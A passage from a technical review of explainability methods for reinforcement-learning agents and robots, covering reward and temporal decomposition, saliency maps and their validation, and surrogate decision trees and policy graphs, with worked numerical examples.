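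To give such an explanation, a robot needs separate rewards during training and a learned Q-function for each type of reward. If its makers trained it only on the total reward, they cannot split its Q-values afterwards. They would need to recover the separate rewards, for example by applying the original reward formula to stored experience, and then train a Q-function for each.

### Explaining whole manoeuvres

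Splitting the reward helps less when each action is a tiny movement. If several objects lie to the left of a robot's gripper, moving left brings it closer to all of them, and the user still doesn't know which one it will pick up. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore let the network choose only among whole manoeuvres, such as picking up whatever is at a given point, and a ready-made routine carries out the movement.

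Their simulated arm receives a view of the table from above, 320 by 160 points, and computes Q-values for a pick-up at every point. It uses two networks, one for shape and one for colour. Picking up a cube earns a shape reward of 1, and picking up a bowl earns 0. The colour reward rises in rainbow order from 0 for red to 1 for purple. The arm chooses the point where the sum of the two networks' Q-values is highest. Lu and colleagues used the same approach for a simulated flying agent, with one network for how flat a landing spot was and another for its colour.

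In one example, the arm preferred a blue cube to a red one:

| | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Colour favoured the blue cube by 0.54, which outweighed shape's preference for the other cube by 0.229. The arm acts on the sum of the colour and shape values, so they correctly explain why it chose the blue cube. They are less reliable as descriptions of the objects. The shape values differ considerably even though both objects are cubes. Successfully picking up the blue cube would also immediately earn 0.8 points for colour and 1 for shape, more than the networks predicted for all present and future rewards.

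Lu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to put such numbers into words. The prompt they published has errors in two of the differences in shape, including one wrong sign, and ChatGPT's answers don't mention the discrepancy.

Splitting the reward did not reduce performance. Over ten runs, the arm made the best available choice 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for an arm trained on the combined reward. But the engineers have to choose the properties before training and attach a reward to each. If they don't attach one to weight, the explanation can't include weight as a reason. It also can't cover why the arm swung close to a glass on the way, since the network never chose that movement.

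### Splitting the value by time

Users may also want to know when something will happen. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split by time step, they become:

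- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because it collects the coins sooner that way, but a user couldn't tell this from the discounted values alone (3.26 and 3.52).

Towers enlarges the network's output to produce such lists. For each action, the network gives the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) gives the same proof for the value of a state. The list can't be recovered from the Q-value alone, since many different lists add up to 3.52.

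Training moves the first entry towards the reward the agent receives. It moves each later entry towards the preceding entry in the next state's list, after discounting, because a reward that is six steps away now will be five steps away after the next one. The last entry also includes all rewards beyond the end of the next state's list. Towers found that training only the sum did not produce the right list.

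He tested the method on Atari video games by retraining finished agents to predict their rewards over the next 40 steps. In tests with shorter lists, retrained agents came close to the original scores within 4 million frames of play, about a tenth of the original training. In Space Invaders, the lists showed a likely reward every eight or nine steps, with the peaks spreading out further into the future. In the submarine game Seaquest, comparing firing with waiting showed that waiting would only delay the next reward slightly.

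A manufacturer could therefore add these lists to a finished robot, but only by training a new network. The lists come from the network that chooses the robot's actions only if the new network replaces the old one. Otherwise, they describe a copy of the old network and could be wrong wherever the two differ. A list of fixed length also gives users little information about tasks in which rewards are rare. Each entry can cover several steps, so six five-step entries reach 30 steps ahead, but the timing is then less precise.

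Timing alone can still conceal a risk. The 6 points that the navigation robot expects on its third step straight on, for example, are an average of reaching the goal and hitting the chair. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, avoid this by letting engineers choose which outcome to predict at each step:

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[o_h \mid s, a\right]$$

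Here o_h is the outcome h steps after the robot takes action a in state s, and the average is over what can happen if the robot follows its policy π from then on. The outcome can be one type of reward, or an event that counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the event "collision", the robot could report a 20 per cent chance of hitting the chair on the third step. As in the learned success table, there is no discount.

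This method is the most promising of these approaches for a robot already in use because it leaves the existing policy unchanged. It learns from recorded steps and extends its predictions one step at a time, using the estimate for nine steps to learn the one for ten. To compare two actions, it needs experience of both. A robot that always turns left at the chair collects no evidence about going straight on, so it would have to try that in a simulator or under supervision.

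The list of predictions also has to end at some step, so it omits any later rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a list of 100 steps, or ten seconds for the Go2, can leave out up to 37 per cent of the largest possible Q-value.

This does not contradict the theorem of Yau and colleagues, because the method uses new experience as well as the finished policy. It predicts what will happen under that policy, so for the poorly trained blackjack agent it would give the real chance of going bust, not the exaggerated expectation that made the agent too cautious.

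### Answering "why not?" with extra predictors

A user who asks why the robot didn't go straight on has already named the alternative. To answer such questions, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train additional networks alongside the policy, which they call influence predictors. Each deals with one source of reward, such as the goal or a staircase, and learns towards the target

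$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

where r^c is the reward from source c. The absolute value turns a penalty into a strength of influence, so places near the stairs get high values.

When the user suggests another action, the system simulates two futures, one with the robot's choice and one with the user's. It averages each predictor's values along each path and states the clearest differences in a sentence. In one example, the robot explains that going up would lead past the stairs, whereas "going down feels safer".

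Such sentences helped people predict an agent's moves, but they can exaggerate a danger. The formula always takes the largest value in the next state, so the stairs predictor is calculated as if the robot will head for the stairs. The result measures how quickly the robot could reach the stairs rather than how likely its policy is to take it there. A robot that always passed the stairs safely could still give them as a reason for going another way. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same flaw in parts that were each calculated with their own next action. In the first experiment, a simple grid, the predictors had a discount factor of 0.5, so a danger's influence halved with each additional step.

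Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched the policy. In the grid, combining the predictors' values gave the same action as the policy 72 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent with a trained classifier. Agreement rose to 83 per cent in states where at least one influence was above 0.1. In a more complex game with 15 predictors and a different training method, the combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3 per cent on average over nine runs on one map. These results suggest the predictors retain much of the information behind the policy's choices, but a sentence about the stairs could still give the wrong reason for a particular choice.

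The method doesn't alter the policy, but the engineers have to record the source of every reward and train a predictor for each source while the robot learns. It also needs a simulator, or a learned model of the surroundings, whenever a user asks a question. Reward decomposition needs neither to compare two actions because it already has values for both. In someone's home, the simulation would have to include recent changes, such as a chair the owner moved that morning.

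## Showing which parts of the input mattered

The explanations so far concern what a robot predicts will happen. A user may also want to know what the robot reacted to, such as whether it turned left because of the chair or the wall behind it. A *saliency map* is a picture that marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered for a decision, often as coloured patches on a camera image. Researchers first developed these maps mainly for image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, they often apply them to agents that play old Atari video games, where the input is the screen image.

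Researchers compute these maps by changing parts of the input, by tracing the output back through the network, or by dividing the output among the inputs. An imaginary robot that measures distance to its left, front and right shows how much the results can differ. Its policy ignores the left reading and sets the forward speed, in metres per second, to half the smaller of the front and right readings, in metres. Each reading is 3 metres when nothing is in range. The readings are now 3 metres on the left, 1 metre in front and 1.2 metres on the right, so the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second. With nothing in range, it would drive at 1.5 metres per second.

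### Blurring a patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the network's output changes. The altered image is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

Here I is the original image, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is strongest at the pixel (i, j) and fades out around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the patch is then

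$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \right\rVert^2$$

where π_u is the list of the network's raw scores for all possible actions. In other words, one squares the change in each score, adds up the squares and halves the sum. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down takes 256 extra runs of the network for an image of 80 by 80 pixels. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the network might react to the edges of the square.

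For the invented robot, the closest equivalent to blurring is replacing a reading with 3 metres. Replacing the front reading raises the speed from 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second. Replacing the right-hand reading changes nothing, because the object in front still limits the speed. The right-hand object would therefore be missing from the map, even though it would limit the robot to 0.6 metres per second if the way ahead were clear.

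The choice of replacement value also matters. A zero from a distance sensor means that an object is touching the robot, not that information is missing. If 0 were used instead of 3 metres, replacing either of the two readings would make the robot stop, and both would look equally important.

### Tracing the output back

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Software can calculate it for all inputs in a single backward pass through the network. For the invented robot, it is 0.5 metres per second per metre for the front reading and zero for the other two. The zero for the right-hand reading holds only for small changes, because that reading determines the speed as soon as the front one exceeds 1.2 metres.

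Gradient maps of images often look like noise. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this is because the tiny image changes they are based on need not correspond to anything physical. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with 20 copies to track how the maps change during training.

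Relevance methods start from the output and pass it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share that depends on what it contributed. In the simplest version, the shares are proportional to the contributions, and the front reading of the invented robot receives the whole 0.5 metres per second. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that, in earlier tests on image classifiers, some gradient and relevance maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. Gradient and relevance methods also need access to the inside of the network, whereas blurring needs only its inputs and outputs.

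### Sharing the output among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a policy, they divide the output among the n inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\right]$$

F is the set of all inputs, C is a set of inputs that doesn't include input i, and v(C) is the robot's output given only the inputs in C. The formula averages how much the output changes when input i is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs one by one.

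Suppose an unknown reading counts as 3 metres, so the invented robot starts at 1.5 metres per second. If the front reading is added first, it lowers the speed by 1.0, to 0.5, and the right-hand reading then changes nothing. If the right-hand reading is added first, it lowers the speed by 0.9, to 0.6, and the front reading then lowers it by another 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, the front reading's share is −0.55 and the right-hand reading's is −0.45. The left-hand reading never changes the speed, so its share is zero.

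| Method | Left | Front | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in speed if the reading becomes 3 m | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Change in speed if the reading becomes 0 m | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Gradient (m/s per metre) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Relevance (m/s) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shapley value (m/s) | 0 | −0.55 | −0.45 |

Every row is correct for the same policy. A user who asks why the robot is so slow needs the Shapley values, which show that both objects are slowing it down. Before moving the object in front, a user needs the first row, which shows that the robot will speed up by only 0.1. A glowing outline around that object wouldn't help much in either case.

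The Shapley values add up to −1.0, the difference between 1.5 and 0.5. They also give equal shares to inputs with equal effects and nothing to inputs with no effect. These properties, together with a rule for combining policies, allow only one way of dividing the output, which is the main argument for using Shapley values.

That uniqueness doesn't extend to v(C), because someone has to decide what the robot would do without a reading. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mainly uses the policy's average behaviour across the states it visits that match the known inputs. In a flat with narrow corridors, the left and right distances tend to shrink together. The left-hand reading would then get some credit for what it reveals about the right-hand one, even though the policy ignores the left-hand reading. Filling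 in unknown readings independently of the known ones avoids this, but it can create scans that no real room would produce.

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a car to show how much depends on such assumptions. The car turns right at a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance of its destination. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5. If the car could also have worked out the turn from the distance alone, the direction and the distance get 0.25 each, even though the car turns right with certainty in both cases.

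The sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the length of its journey, because both routes from the junction are equally long. Explaining an action therefore doesn't necessarily explain its result. The earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) similarly argues that dividing up a Q-value explains the agent's prediction, not how well the agent will actually perform.

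Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every subset of inputs. Three readings have 8 subsets, but the Go2's 30 lidar distances have more than a billion, so in practice researchers sample some of the possible orders in which inputs can be added.

### Counting only the chosen action

A part of the input can affect the network's output without having much to do with the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess, where the program Stockfish traps two enemy pieces with a bishop. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so older methods highlight the queen, although it has no part in the trap.

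Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into probabilities:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

If removing a piece lowers all Q-values by the same amount, these probabilities stay the same. The drop in the chosen action's probability, Δp, therefore measures only the effect that is specific to that action. The method also calculates D, a standard measure of how much the removal changes the other actions' probabilities relative to one another, and combines the two:

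$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

K and the saliency shrink as the effect on the other actions grows. This discount can lower the saliency of a feature that the user needs to know about. Suppose the navigation robot from the earlier example can also turn right, with a Q-value of 9. Removing the chair raises the Q-value for going straight from 7.87 to 11.79 and leaves the Q-values for the two turns unchanged, so the probability of turning left falls from 0.91 to 0.43. The chair's saliency would be 0.65 if K were 1, but the discount lowers it to 0.48 because the chair mainly affects going straight, which the robot didn't do. A user who asks "Why didn't it go straight on?" needs to know about that effect.

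Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who solved 57 per cent of puzzles without a map and 72 per cent with one from SARFA. They did worse with the older maps than with none, solving 41 per cent with the blur method's formula and 25 per cent with a method that uses only the chosen move's Q-value. The study shows that SARFA's maps point to pieces worth looking at, but not that they accurately show which pieces affected Stockfish's choice of move, since a map drawn by a chess teacher might have helped even more.

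Removing pieces also can't show that an empty square matters, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. A navigation robot similarly depends on empty floor.

### Changing the game to test the claims

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they used them to explain what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with any further evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

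Atrey and colleagues then trained an agent on each of two Atari games and tested three such explanations: gradient, blur and object-masking maps. Blurring or masking pixels can produce images that never occur in a game, and a network's response to those images may mean little. For their tests, the researchers instead used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects and let the game draw the new screen.

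In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps tend to highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If they have, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

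In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the highlighting of the score barely changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was at most 0.27.

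The third explanation was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because close ones seemed to be highlighted more. Over 1,000 frames, only two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and highlighting, and those two correlations had opposite signs. For one enemy the correlation was −0.275, which is consistent with the explanation. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, that correlation shrank to −0.028.

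The maps marked the score as important, and changing the score affected the agent's play, so the maps were right on this one point. But nobody could have predicted from the strength of the highlighting how the agent would behave or which changes would hurt its play.

The Breakout result is harder to interpret. If the agent nearly always dug its tunnels in the same place, it might have learned to respond only to tunnels there. A faithful map would then change when the tunnel moved, and the mistake would be in the general claim about tunnels, not in the map. The experiments also cover only two games and one training algorithm.

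### Randomised weights and uncovered pixels

Huber and colleagues checked the maps directly against the network. They compared five methods that make maps by changing the input, including the blur method and SARFA, on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. First they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it a great deal.

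Most of the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but the blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random, although this layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action. This happened because the formula for the blur maps adds up changes in the scores of all actions. Using black circles instead of blurring gave much the same result, but when Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the weights. This supports Puri's argument for maps specific to one action, with evidence that doesn't rely on what people find helpful.

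The second test started from a completely covered screen and uncovered the most highlighted pixels first. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. The results depended heavily on how the researchers covered the screen. For the Pac-Man agent's Q-values, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the test also used black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test covered the screen with random noise instead, the same maps scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85.

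No method did well in every version of the test, even after the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations of settings. SARFA was best at finding the parts of the input that favoured the chosen action over others, while simply covering patches was better at finding the parts that affected the value of the whole situation. For example, the displayed score indicates how well the game is going but not which way to move, and every method except SARFA regularly highlighted it. However, the appendix gives SARFA's formula with D in place of K, which would give more weight to parts that affect other actions. If the code used the same formula, the comparison does not quite test Puri's method.

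### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration. A map can suggest what to test, as long as the researcher then states which concept the agent may have learned and how the agent should behave if it has, and changes the game to check that prediction.

Greydanus and colleagues had already shown that maps can reveal a problem that watching an agent doesn't. They trained agents to imitate an expert player. Some agents saw a few added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's next move, while others saw random pixels there and had to learn from the game itself. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. In all three games, the maps clearly showed which agents were using the hints. The researchers could check this because they had planted the hints and knew which agents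 had received them.

In another case, maps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed almost no response to the ghosts that chase the player. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they found that the agent received a reward of zero for being caught. They also concluded from a map of a strong Pong agent that it had overfitted to its predictable opponent, but they didn't report changing the opponent to check.

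### From game screens to robots

SARFA needs a list of actions to compare, but a velocity command is a set of continuous numbers. One can instead compute a separate map for each number. *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of the forward speed to compute a map for a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning, which receives 15 lidar distances and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Because the map leaves out the turning speed, it can explain why the robot slowed down but not why it turned left.

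Most of the gradients were near zero or positive, meaning the robot drives faster when it has more space. To display them in virtual reality, the researchers dropped the signs, rescaled the values at each moment to run from 0 to 1, and gave each object an outline whose thickness depended on its highest value. The largest gradient always becomes 1, however small it is, so an object can get the thickest outline even when nothing nearby has much effect on the speed.

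Replacing a lidar reading with an arbitrary number can produce a scan that no real scene would cause. Remman and Lekkas (2025) avoid this in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* by adding circles and rectangles to the scene and calculating what the lidar would measure. A search procedure then adjusts the shapes until the policy gives the command the user asked about. They demonstrated this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in simulation and in the real world.

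Many robot policies also use earlier inputs. The blur formula changes only the current image, so an object in view a second ago can affect the action without appearing on the map. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of their agents' memory by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball hit the paddle, but they warn that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

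*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares robot policies that learned by imitation. The maps for policies that use past inputs sometimes highlighted seemingly trivial things, and they matched human intuition less well than the maps for a policy without memory. Yet the policies that use past inputs coped better with changed backgrounds, so a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that a robot will be reliable.

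Researchers still use maps in the way Atrey and colleagues criticised. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), for example, presents maps concentrated on the object and the gripper as support for a new way of processing camera images, although it also reports performance figures. *See like a Robot* (2026) supplements its gradient maps with a test. Its policy receives the three-dimensional position of every point in the image. Hiding the points on the target object and the robot lowered the success rate at picking up and placing objects, but hiding equally large areas elsewhere, or the same number of scattered points, left it at about 52 per cent. This shows that the policy uses those regions, but it is weaker evidence for the gradient maps, since hiding the target would hamper almost any policy that works.

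The most thorough recent measurement is in Kim and Park's *IMPACT-VLA* (2026). They studied a vision-language-action model on 30 simulated tasks. Its four inputs were a fixed camera, a wrist camera, eight numbers describing the robot's position, and the written instruction. They split a successful run of each task into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as a separate unit. To measure how much a unit mattered, they replaced it with a neutral value, such as an average image, and ran the whole task again. They then used Shapley values to divide the chance of success, rather than a single movement, among the units.

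In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next, which a single map for the whole task would not have shown. For tasks that required reaching a particular goal, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and position readings mattered more later.

Kim and Park also removed the highest-ranked units and measured how much success dropped. On their scale, where higher is better, ranking units by Shapley values scored 0.81, ranking them by how much they changed the next action scored 0.67, and a random ranking scored 0.28. An input can thus have a large immediate effect on the robot's movement without mattering much for the task, because the robot can correct itself later. But the simpler method of removing each unit in turn scored 0.78, and its difference from Shapley values was not statistically clear. Shapley values had a clearer advantage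 in the reverse test, which kept only the highest-ranked units, though all methods scored low on it, at most 0.10.

The rankings were fairly similar across average, grey, blurred and noisy replacements, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. This is more reassuring than the Atari results, although it covers only one model in simulation. The method also takes a lot of computing. A task with five phases has 20 units, and sampling 128 orders takes 2,688 runs from the same starting position, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a robot in a home kitchen.

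## Copying the network into a model people can read

A saliency map covers one decision, so a user who wants to know how the robot behaves in general would need thousands of them. Another approach is to train a *surrogate model*, a simpler copy of the network's policy that people can read while the network keeps controlling the robot. Saulières found 34 works that do this in reinforcement learning. Half use decision trees and nine use graphs.

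A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. For the navigation robot, the first question might be whether anything in front is closer than 0.8 metres. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action for the robot to take.

### Correcting the copy's mistakes

The obvious method is to run the policy, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to the record. But one small mistake can take the copy into a state that the policy would have avoided. The record has no example for that state, so the next mistake is likely to be worse. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in a procedure called VIPER:

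1. Run the policy and record each state with the action the policy chose.
2. Fit a decision tree to the record.
3. Let the tree control the robot, usually in a simulator, and record the states it gets into.
4. Feed those states to the policy and record what it would have done in each.
5. Add these examples to the record, fit a new tree and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the tree that performs best in validation.

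An older procedure, DAgger, already worked this way. VIPER adds a weight for each state, so that the tree learns mainly from states where a mistake is expensive:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the value of following the policy from state s, so the weight is how much value the robot would lose by taking the worst action. Next to the chair, turning left was worth 11.56 and going straight 7.87, which gives a weight of 3.69. On open floor, the worst action might lower the value by only 0.1. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws examples from the record in proportion to these weights, so it is about 37 times as likely to pick the state next to the chair as the one on open floor.

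For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a few numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. Harder tasks still produce very large trees. A tree copied from the network controlling a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may be able to perform as well.

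### Measuring agreement

*Fidelity* is the usual measure of how well a copy matches the policy. If the robot chooses from a list of actions, it is the share of states in which both choose the same one. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(x) = \pi(x)\right]$$

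Here π is the policy, π̂ is the copy and D is a set of states not used to fit the copy. The bracket equals 1 if π and π̂ agree and 0 if they don't.

Two continuous commands are almost never exactly equal, so for these one measures the average gap as a share of the output's range:

$$E = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\left|\hat{\pi}(x) - \pi(x)\right|}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

A copy can closely match the original network on recorded states and still behave differently when it takes control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree matched a pole-balancing controller fairly closely on recorded states. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched the force rapidly back and forth, which the original controller didn't do.

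### A ship that docks itself

The most detailed robotic example is a simulated ship in a model of Trondheim harbour. A network trained by reinforcement learning docks the ship from up to 400 metres away. The network receives nine numbers describing the ship's position, heading and velocity, and the nearest obstacle. It sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, copied this network into a *linear model tree*. Each leaf of such a tree calculates every output as a weighted sum of the inputs, instead of giving a fixed action. Thrust can therefore change smoothly with distance within one leaf, while an ordinary tree would need many leaves to approximate the same change. When the tree steered the ship, the ship hit an obstacle about 3 per cent more often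 than when the network did.

A second study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), fixed the order in which the tree could test the inputs, with position and heading first, then the obstacle, then velocity. This made the trees smaller and more accurate.

| Tree | Leaves | Average error, by output |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
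| Second study, free order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Second study, fixed order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Second study, fixed order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |

Building a tree with 50 leaves took 118 seconds with the fixed order and 171 without it. The errors of the 312-leaf tree had a standard deviation more than twice their average size, so some were much larger than the average in the table. Some errors in a thruster's angle are harmless, because the angle makes no difference when the thruster produces no force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total force on the ship, the paths and the rewards. They concluded that the network still steered better than any of the trees.

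During docking, the tree runs alongside the network and calculates how much each input contributed to each output:

$$I_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

x_i is the value of input i and w_i its weight in the current leaf. Take an invented leaf that adds 3 kilonewtons of thrust for every metre to the berth and subtracts 20 for every metre per second of speed. At 10 metres and 1 metre per second, the contributions are +30 and −20, so distance gets a share of 60 per cent and speed −40 per cent.

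When the ship is at the berth, the distance to the berth is zero, so its share is also zero, even though arriving is presumably why the ship should stop. In the first study, the obstacle inputs had the largest shares once the ship had docked. The researchers considered this correct because those inputs were still changing, but the formula would have given the distance almost no share anyway. The shares also leave out the questions that led to the leaf, and a leaf with a constant output gives no explanation.

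Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. Developers get graphs of every input, output and share over time, which they can study at leisure. A seafarer may have only seconds to decide whether to take over, so that display shows the ship, its thrusters and the importance of four things: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Each importance figure adds up the sizes of the shares across all five outputs and ignores their signs, so a seafarer can see that the obstacle mattered, but not whether it made the ship speed up or slow down. The researchers didn't test either display on users, and they acknowledge that even their smaller trees are too large for a person to follow as a whole.

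### Finding a state that would change the action

The same trees can help answer "why not?" questions with a *counterfactual explanation*, for example that the ship would have reversed its thrust if it had been five metres closer to the quay. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, start from the leaf that the current state belongs to and sort the other leaves by how close they are in the tree. Within each nearby leaf, an optimiser looks for a state x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

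$$z = |x - x'| + (Y - y')^2 + \lVert x - x' \rVert_0 + \lVert y - y' \rVert_0$$

x and y are the current state and action, y′ is the tree's action in state x′, and Y is the action the user asked about. The last two terms count how many inputs and outputs change, since people find it easier to follow an explanation with few changes. This version follows the paper's description. The printed formula has minus signs before the last three terms, which would favour actions far from Y and explanations with many changes.

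Finally, the software feeds x′ to the network and reports the network's action rather than the tree's. The statement is therefore true of the network even if the tree is a poor copy. The search may still miss a simpler answer, either because the tree is a poor copy or because its first question separates two neighbouring states, which can put them far apart in the tree.

An explanation took an average of 0.036 seconds for the ship and 0.21 seconds for a simulated pendulum over 250 states, which is fast enough to use during operation. But some of the pendulum's explanations were physically impossible. Its inputs included the horizontal and vertical position of the tip, and changing only one usually moves the tip off the circle it swings on. Using the angle as an input instead solved the problem. A ship has more inputs that depend on one another, and engineers may not know all the dependencies.

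In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) place this method on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, which deals with what might have been. But the method covers only what the network would have done in another state, so a captain who wants to know whether the ship would then have hit the quay also needs a simulator.

### Graphs of observed behaviour

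Engineers can also build a copy without access to the network. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) record an agent at work and describe each state with a few readable facts, such as "holding a dish". Each distinct description becomes a point in a graph, and arrows between the points show how often the agent took each action and where it led.

People then guess what the agent might want. They define each such desire d as a set of states and the action that would fulfil it there, for example handing over soup at the counter. The agent's *intention* to fulfil it from state s is

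$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

The sum runs over all paths p from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, P(p) is the probability of path p, and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire. If a robot facing a chair gets round it in 90 per cent of recorded cases and then reaches the goal in 95 per cent of those, its intention to reach the goal is 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. The user sets a threshold, and only intentions above it count.

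Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on agents in the cooking game *Overcooked*. According to one agent's graph, the agent intended to "deliver soup", with an intention of 0.82. The graph also gave how it would do this, which was to pick up the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. The explanation for why it picked up the soup was a 99 per cent probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in the intention.

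The last answer is weak because the intention already reflects what the agent usually does. The more predictable an action is, the less it can raise the figure, and the weaker the reason the graph gives for it.

A lower threshold lets the graph explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions go unfulfilled. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of these intentions were fulfilled. Behaviour that fits none of the guessed desires remains unexplained. The graph also gives little information about actions the agent never took in a given state.

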